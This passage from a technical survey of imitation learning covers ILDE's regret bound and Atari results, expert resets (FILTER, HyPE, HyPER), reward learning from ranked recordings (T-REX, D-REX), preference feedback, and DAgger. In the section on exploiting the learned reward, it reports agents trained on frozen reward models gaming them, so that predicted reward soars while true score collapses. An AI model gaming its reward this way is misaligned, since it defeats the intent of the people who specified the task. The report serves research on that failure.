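The bound does not give the same rate for the true return, because the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference. Reducing τ weakens the penalty but makes the bound larger, since part of it is proportional to 1/(τK). If the loss from the penalty is proportional to τ, the best τ is about 1/√K, and the total error again shrinks only as 1/√K. Zhou and colleagues note that their result therefore doesn't contradict the lower bounds that imply a slower rate for the ordinary imitation gap. Like OPT-AIL, their method assumes a form of Bellman completeness.

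Practical systems often start from a cloned policy, which most of this theory does not cover. Xu and colleagues (2026), who study pretraining, point out that earlier analyses of adversarial imitation with practice all start from random policies and rewards.

### ILDE: imitation with two kinds of exploration

Zhao and colleagues' method, imitation learning with double exploration (ILDE), combines an exploration bonus with GIRIL's curiosity reward and tests the result on Atari. Each round of practice has four steps:

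1. The current policy plays 32 games in parallel for 128 steps each.
2. VAIL's discriminator, which works with limited information about its input, trains to separate these steps from the demonstration.
3. Each step receives the reward r + λL + b, where r is the discriminator's reward, L is GIRIL's prediction error, b is the exploration bonus, and λ = 10.
4. PPO updates the policy.

The bonus is based on *state entropy*, a measure of how widely the agent's states are spread:

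b(s) = log(‖y − y_k‖ + 1)

Here y is a list of features describing the state, and y_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the other states in the batch. A state at distance 0.5 from this neighbour has a bonus of 0.41, and one at distance 20 has a bonus of 3.04.

Unlike a count, this bonus compares a state only with others in the same batch. A screen that the agent has seen in every earlier batch can still receive a large bonus if it is rare in the latest one. The bonus also does not solve the noisy-TV problem, because random images are usually far from one another and would keep receiving a large bonus.

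#### What the regret bound covers

For the theory, Zhao and colleagues analyse a different version of ILDE, which uses the bonus D and a slower policy update. Its aim is to minimise the imitation gap *minus* λ times the curiosity reward, so the best policy under this objective is generally not the expert's. The *regret* is the agent's total shortfall relative to that best policy over T practice episodes. With high probability, it is at most of order

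H^(8/3)·(dim·log 𝒩)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + ε_E·T

where dim is the generalised eluder dimension and 𝒩 the covering number of the value functions. Dividing by T gives the average shortfall per episode. The first term then shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much practice. The second term becomes ε_E, which no amount of exploration reduces.

ε_E is the largest difference, over all candidate rewards, between the average return in the demonstrations and the expert's expected return. Zhao and colleagues call it a weak assumption that this error is limited, because a standard inequality bounds it. For one fixed reward between −1 and 1 per step, n independent demonstrations and 95% confidence, that inequality gives

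error ≤ H·√(2·log 40 / n)

With n = 1, the bound is 2.7H, which is more than the largest possible difference of 2H. Reducing it to 0.1H takes 738 demonstrations.

The problem is worse for the short recordings in the Atari tests, because the theorem assumes complete demonstrations. A recorded full game of Qbert has 1,881 steps, while the test demonstration has about 79. If one of the candidate rewards pays 1 per step, the missing steps alone create an error of about 1,800. Zhao and colleagues state that their analysis does not apply directly to the version they tested.

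#### Was it the first guarantee of its kind?

Zhao and colleagues describe their ILDE theorem as the first guarantee for imitation learning with nonlinear function approximation, which is incorrect as stated. OPT-AIL's guarantee, from November 2024, already covers general function classes, including neural networks that satisfy its assumptions. Foster and colleagues' 2024 guarantee for behaviour cloning also allows nonlinear policies. The teams may have worked in parallel, and ILDE's theorem does cover an objective that includes curiosity, which OPT-AIL's does not.

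OPT-AIL's bound also scales better with the error ε, since reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as much practice, compared with 1,000 times under ILDE's bound. ILDE also assumes that its value class can express the expected next value for every possible value function, whereas OPT-AIL requires this only for functions in its own class. Finally, ILDE requires the reward loss to be convex in the reward's parameters, which is generally false for neural networks.

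### Six games with a tenth of a one-life demonstration

Zhao and colleagues tested ILDE in the same setting as IQ-Learn, on six Atari games, using 10% of a one-life demonstration for each game. These recordings last from about 12 steps in Star Gunner to about 200 in Demon Attack. As in the original GIRIL experiment, the agents trained for 50 million steps and the expert, a PPO agent, trained for 10 million. They did ten runs per game.

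The table shows which rewards each version used and its average score, where 1 is the expert's score.

| Rewards | Average score | Games above the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, curiosity and bonus (ILDE) | 5.33 | 6 |
| Curiosity (GIRIL) | 4.87 | 5 |
| Curiosity and bonus | 4.71 | 5 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 | 4 |
| Imitation and bonus | 0.64 | 2 |
| Imitation (VAIL) | 0.37 | 1 |

ILDE overtook the expert on most games before the full 50 million steps. On Beam Rider, Demon Attack, Battle Zone and Qbert, it was permanently ahead after 4 to 6 million steps, fewer than the expert was trained for. On Krull and Star Gunner, this took more than 40 million.

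The averages hide large differences between runs. The next table gives the mean and standard deviation for the three best versions.

| Game | Expert | GIRIL | Curiosity and bonus | ILDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 8,524 ± 1,085 | 11,453 ± 2,416 | 11,453 ± 2,319 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 72,381 ± 19,851 | 60,931 ± 10,376 | 64,498 ± 13,294 |
| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 25,203 ± 22,868 | 43,708 ± 22,733 | 59,109 ± 25,575 |
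| Qbert | 6,246 | 76,491 ± 81,265 | 54,169 ± 68,305 | 70,566 ± 75,310 |
| Krull | 6,520 | 20,935 ± 23,796 | 27,495 ± 28,773 | 23,716 ± 16,790 |
| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 542 ± 188 | 16,526 ± 32,946 | 25,361 ± 38,557 |

On Star Gunner, ILDE's standard deviation is larger than its mean, which suggests that a few very successful runs raised the average. ILDE's lead over GIRIL across the six games is 0.46, with a standard error of about 1.0, so the experiment does not show that ILDE is better on average. The improvement is clearer on Beam Rider and Battle Zone, where it exceeds three standard errors.

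Qbert dominates the overall averages. On the other five games, ILDE averages 4.14, the version with curiosity and the bonus 3.96, and GIRIL 3.40. Adding the bonus to curiosity therefore seems to help on these games as a group, even though it lowers the six-game average.

### How much the demonstrations contribute

Removing the curiosity reward lowers ILDE's average score by 88%, compared with 34% for removing the bonus and 12% for removing the imitation reward. These percentages add up to more than 100 because the rewards affect one another.

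Even the 12% is uncertain. Without the imitation reward, the mean score is the same on Beam Rider, higher on Krull and lower on the other four games. The difference is less than 1.5 standard errors on every game. The average difference is about 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.9, so the imitation reward may have contributed nothing.

The results on learning speed support the same conclusion. On average, ILDE needed 23% less training than GIRIL to stay above the expert, and the version without the imitation reward needed 25% less. Most of the improvement in both cases came from Battle Zone, where GIRIL did not stay above the expert until near the end of training.

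The demonstrations also affect ILDE through the curiosity reward, because GIRIL's model trains on them. The 12% therefore measures the discriminator's contribution, not that of the demonstrations as a whole. An agent trained only on the state-entropy bonus would use no demonstrations and so would help separate the two, but the comparison does not include one.

A test with noisy demonstrations gives some indirect evidence. Zhao and colleagues recorded new Beam Rider demonstrations in which, with a given probability, a random action replaced the expert's choice.

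| Probability of a random action | ILDE's score on Beam Rider |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11,453 |
| 0.01 | 12,353 |
| 0.05 | 8,893 |
| 0.1 | 9,935 |
| 0.3 | 9,728 |
| 0.5 | 10,735 |

Replacing half the expert's decisions with random ones lowers the score by only 6%. They interpret this as robustness to noise, but it probably means the agent does not depend much on the expert's skill. This fits the idea that the recording mainly determines what the curiosity model treats as familiar. The test covers only one game, and even a noisy recording contains some of the expert's decisions.

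Giving curiosity too much weight can also lower scores. On Beam Rider, ILDE scored 12,600 with a curiosity weight of λ = 2 and 8,973 with λ = 20. Without any curiosity reward, it scored 3,233.

### Smaller gains on simulated robots

Zhao and colleagues also tested ILDE on four simulated control tasks with physical measurements as inputs. Each agent had four demonstrations and 10 million steps of practice, again with ten runs per task.

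| Task | VAIL | GIRIL | ILDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −499 ± 183 | −60 ± 24 | −51 ± 15 |
| Hopper | 1,264 ± 783 | 1,447 ± 273 | 1,878 ± 690 |
| Walker2d | 879 ± 825 | 997 ± 575 | 998 ± 694 |
| Humanoid Standup | 52,635 ± 6,370 | 76,134 ± 10,826 | 77,887 ± 6,123 |

ILDE has the highest mean on every task, but its lead over GIRIL is small compared with the variation between runs, except perhaps on Hopper. Its Hopper score is about half the 3,614 that Ho and Ermon's GAIL reached with four short demonstrations, although GAIL trained for 25 million steps and the two studies may have used different versions of the task.

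Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE relies partly on a match between novelty and the true reward, which is consistent with these smaller gains. They also say the results may indicate that ILDE "does not (only) extrapolate the intention in the partial demonstration".

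## Methods that need more than demonstrations: resets, rankings and corrections

Curiosity rewards and exploration bonuses change how an agent searches, but they add no information about what the expert wants or would do. Other methods supplement the demonstrations with a simulator that can start the agent in the expert's states, a ranking of recordings from worst to best, or an expert who corrects the agent during training.

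### Starting in the expert's states

Adversarial imitation repeatedly trains a policy on a new reward, and each time the agent may have to search for behaviour that earns it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) uses a tree-structured environment to show how long this search can take.

Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between left and right. The expert always goes left, and only the end of that path gives a reward of 1. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths, and a learner that starts at the first choice may have to try nearly all of them before it finds the reward. With |A| actions and a horizon of H, standard inverse reinforcement learning can need on the order of |A|^H interactions. Even if the learned reward favours the expert's whole path, a standard algorithm still has to try the other paths to find out that they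 are worse, according to *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

If the simulator can place the learner in any state from the demonstration, the learner can work backwards:

1. It starts in the expert's state before the last choice and tries both actions. Going left pays 1.
2. It starts one choice earlier, tries both actions, and then follows the rule it has just learned. Going left pays 1 again.
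3. It continues in this way until it reaches the top of the tree.

This takes 2 × 20 = 40 attempts. Behaviour cloning would solve this tree without any practice, but practice also shows the learner the consequences of its own later mistakes. In another example from Swamy and colleagues, an expert walks along the middle of three rows, and the bottom row gives no reward. Suppose the learner sometimes moves down by mistake on the second step. A cloned policy still goes straight on the first step, as the expert did, but a learner that practises learns to move up first, so that the later mistake only takes it back to the middle row.

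In general, each round of training needs at most about

log(|Π||F|/δ) · H³|A|² / ε²

interactions, where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, and ε is the allowed training error. For a tree with two actions and 100 steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 6 × 10¹⁰, ignoring constants, while the tree has about 10³⁰ paths. For the 20-step tree, the bound is higher than the cost of trying every path, so the guarantee is useful only for long horizons.

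The drawback of resets is that a learner starting at a random point of an H-step demonstration practises the first step in only one episode out of H, on average. Suppose H = 100 and the learner makes a fatal error on the first step 10% of the time. Its average training error is 0.001, but it loses 10 of 100 steps on average when it starts from the beginning. The worst-case imitation gap is again proportional to H², as in the classical bound for cloning. Swamy and colleagues therefore also propose FILTER, which mixes expert resets with ordinary starts. They found that on walking robots, resetting half the time worked better than always resetting, while in mazes, where exploration is harder, always resetting worked better.

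### Mixing expert data into practice

Many tasks do not allow resets to arbitrary states. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the agent's value function on a mixture of the agent's steps and the expert's. Its method, HyPE, resembles SQIL, but it scores both kinds of step with the current learned reward rather than a fixed 0 or 1. The expert's steps show the agent where the reward is, so it needs to search less.

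This is enough because the learner only has to do as well as the expert under each learned reward. Each round's reward must score the expert above the learner, but another policy may score higher than both. Searching for that policy would waste practice and could lead the learner away from the expert.

A second method, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment and performs the resets inside it. Ren and colleagues compared the methods in a large simulated maze, where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without receiving any task reward:

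| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Earlier interactive methods, including FILTER | zero reward |
| HyPE | above zero but below behaviour cloning |
| HyPE with resets in the simulator | above behaviour cloning |
| HyPER, with resets only in its model | above behaviour cloning |

HyPER matched behaviour cloning with about a tenth of the practice that HyPE needed with real resets. FILTER scored zero, although Swamy and colleagues had reported strong results for it in the same kind of maze. Their version also included the expert's steps in the policy's training data, so resets alone do not explain its earlier success.

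HyPER's advantage depends on having enough data to learn an accurate model. On the walking robots, it learned quickly from 64 demonstrations. With only five, it performed poorly, while HyPE still learned faster than the other model-free inverse reinforcement learning methods. HyPER's theoretical guarantee also depends on a very accurate model. Its error bound includes the term 2√ε_M · H², where ε_M is the model's average error. With ε_M = 0.0001 and H = 100, this term is 200, the largest possible gap when each step's reward lies between −1 and 1.

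### When resets are realistic

Most simulators can restore a saved state, so it is reasonable to require resets for games and simulated robots. But a video of the screen is not enough for a reset. An Atari emulator needs the contents of the console's memory, which the player would have to save while recording. If the game has no randomness, replaying the recorded actions from the start would also work.

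A real robot cannot jump to the middle of a task, but a cloned policy can act first and then hand control to the learner. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) tested this substitute on simulated robots and found that it helped more when the cloned policy was better. It had no observable benefit on Humanoid, where cloning was poor and most needed help. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead trains a second policy to bring the agent back to expert-like states. Its main policy learns from the task's true reward, so the method would need a learned reward to work for pure imitation.

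The experiments by Swamy and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues used physical measurements rather than images. The most relevant recent evidence for images comes from SAILOR, a 2025 method. Its advantage over cloned policies suggests that searching inside a learned model can also work with camera input.

### Learning a reward from ranked recordings

Resets make practice cheaper, but they do not help to determine the reward. Rankings do. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which trains a reward network on recordings of different quality. The recordings do not need to include actions. For each pair, T-REX minimises

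loss = −log [exp R(better) / (exp R(better) + exp R(worse))]

where R is the sum of the network's rewards over a recording. The fraction is the predicted probability that the better recording ranks higher.

For example, if the network gives a total of 2 to a good Breakout clip and 3 to a bad one, the predicted probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training changes the totals to 4 and 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a reward of zero everywhere counts as a perfect explanation of the data, but here it gives a loss of 0.69 for every pair.

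Rankings can also settle questions that expert recordings leave open. In the earlier grid of six squares, the expert's route was consistent with any reward below 1.11 for the hole, and more recordings of that route could not narrow the range. If someone ranks a recording in which the agent falls into the hole below one in which it only bumps into a wall, the hole's reward must be negative.

#### T-REX on Atari

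Brown and colleagues gave T-REX 12 recordings per game, made by partly trained agents and ranked by true score. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network and trained it on short clips, which turned 12 recordings into thousands of comparisons. They then trained a PPO agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames. The table gives the average score of the best of three runs.

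| Game | Best recording | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

T-REX outscored the best recording on seven of the eight games. On Breakout, its reward was highest for a screen with many bricks missing and lowest for one with the complete wall. Brown and colleagues compared each clip from a worse game with a clip from the same point or later in a better game, which encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses. Curiosity can also push an agent towards late screens, but T-REX's rankings provide evidence that reaching them is good.

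A high score does not always mean that the learned reward is accurate. On Q*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, and the agent succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that no recording showed. On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. T-REX scored zero on Hero, in which the player finds a way through a maze, rescues people and destroys enemies. In a separate test with recordings of novice human players, it also failed on two other maze games, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man.

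#### How hard is ranking for people?

Twelve recordings require at most 66 comparisons, a modest amount of work. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare the recordings, the majority answer was correct for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best recording on five of the eight games. It scored 253.2 on Breakout, where the workers were most accurate, and almost zero on Enduro, where they were least accurate.

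Recordings can sometimes be ranked without anyone judging them. On simulated robots, Brown and colleagues assumed that later recordings of a learning agent were better than earlier ones. With the weakest set of HalfCheetah recordings, an agent trained with T-REX covered a distance of 51.4 using this order and 46.9 using the true ranking, compared with 12.5 in the best recording. Rankings are therefore a realistic requirement when recordings vary in quality and their outcomes are easy to see, but they are impossible when the only recording is a single expert game.

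### Creating the rankings with noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, try to remove the need for a ranker. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let it play with five levels of noise. On Atari, the probability of a random action ranges from 0.02 to 1.
3. Rank games with less noise above games with more noise.
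4. Learn a reward from these rankings with T-REX, and train a new policy on it.

With 20 games at each noise level, D-REX obtains 4,000 ranked pairs without asking anyone to rank them. In theory, seven comparisons are enough to eliminate 99% of candidate rewards, if each rules out half of those that remain. Comparisons between noise levels are less informative than this because many of them provide much the same information.

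Brown and colleagues also tested an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step, a control missing from many of the earlier experiments. This control matters because both T-REX and D-REX convert their Atari rewards to positive numbers, which favours survival. The D-REX agents learned from ten recordings per game.

| Game | Best recording | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
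| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best recording on six games, but the constant reward also did so on three of them: Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. Outscoring the demonstrator on those three is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the demonstrator's goal. Enduro and Seaquest provide much better evidence, because D-REX outscores the recordings there and the constant reward fails, since an agent can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing. On Breakout, T-REX scored 221.3, well above the constant reward's 68.9, so real rankings seem to have helped there.

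D-REX needs a cloned policy that is clearly better than random play. In Yu and colleagues' Breakout experiment, the cloned policy did no better than random, so adding noise would not have produced a useful ranking. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks. It also criticises both methods for training the policy on a fixed reward, which may be wrong in states that the recordings do not cover.

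### Combining demonstrations with human preferences

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) keep updating the reward model while the agent learns. The agent first imitates a human expert. An annotator then compares pairs of about 1.7-second clips from the agent's play, and the reward model learns from these comparisons with the same kind of loss as T-REX. In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that chose the clip with the higher true score.

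Combining demonstrations with preference comparisons beat pure imitation on eight of nine games, and agents outscored the human expert on Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration was difficult, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from preferences alone. On Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. On Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly, demonstrations hurt performance.

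Human annotators were less useful than the program on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to assign high reward to those movements, and the agent got stuck repeating them.

#### Exploiting the learned reward

To test the learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on reward models from successful runs, without updating the models further. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their true score collapsed, because they had found behaviour to which the model wrongly assigned high reward.

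The original agents could find the same kind of loophole, but the annotator then saw clips of the resulting behaviour and marked them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. T-REX and D-REX always use a frozen reward, so no annotator can correct it in this way. This may contribute to T-REX's failure on Hero, although Brown and colleagues attribute that failure to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity.

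Continued feedback takes far more human time than a single ranking. At 300 comparisons per hour, 6,800 comparisons would take about 23 hours for each game. In the T-REX paper, Ibarz and colleagues' method scored 85 on Breakout with 3,400 comparisons, while T-REX scored 221.3 with at most 66. On Hero, Ibarz and colleagues' method scored 35,000 and T-REX scored 0. The two methods used different learning algorithms and demonstrations of very different quality, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the feedback. Still, they suggest that a single ranking can be enough when progress is easy to see, while games with many ways to go wrong may need someone to keep checking the agent.

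### Asking the expert for corrections

Rankings and preferences evaluate behaviour, but they do not give the correct action. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, ask the expert for it directly. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a policy by behaviour cloning.
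2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action is correct in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

If a cloned Breakout agent lets its paddle drift into the left corner, where the expert never goes, the demonstrations do not show it how to return. DAgger collects screens with the paddle in the corner, the expert labels them with the action "move right", and the next policy learns to move back. In early rounds, the expert can also take control part of the time, so a poor policy does not spend all its time in irrelevant states.

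#### The error bound

Let u be Foster and colleagues' μ, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. Let ε_N be the error rate of the best single policy on all the states visited during N rounds. With enough data in each round and about uH rounds, ignoring logarithms, one of DAgger's policies satisfies

imitation gap ≤ u·H·ε_N + a constant

With H = 1,000, ε_N = 0.01 and u = 5, the first term is 50. The classical bound for cloning with the same error rate is εH² = 10,000, ten times the largest possible loss when each step costs at most 1. DAgger's term is smaller because DAgger measures errors in the states the learner itself reaches, so the error rate still applies after the first mistake.

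Corrections help less in some tasks. If a single mistake is fatal, u can be as large as H, and the bound is again quadratic. The error ε_N may also be larger than a cloned policy's error on the expert's states, because one network has to act correctly in a wider range of situations. This form of the bound also relies on exact agreement with the expert, so it is of little use for continuous actions.

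#### When an expert is available

DAgger needs many labels, about 23,000 for ten rounds of one full Breakout game each. A person could provide them by moving a joystick while watching the agent play, but the game would not respond to the joystick, which makes it hard to judge the right action.

The requirement is much easier to meet when the expert is a program. Ross and colleagues used a human expert for a racing game and a near-optimal planner for Super Mario Bros., with features of the game image as the learner's input. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in both games. In a simulator, a planner can use the exact positions of all objects to label states for a policy that sees only images. Using a simulator also avoids the risk of running an unfinished policy on a real robot.

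If the expert is available only during recording, noisy demonstrations like those in Zhang et al. (2025) can provide some of the information that DAgger collects. The noise must push the robot into the kinds of states that the learner will later reach by mistake, whereas DAgger finds those states by letting the learner act.
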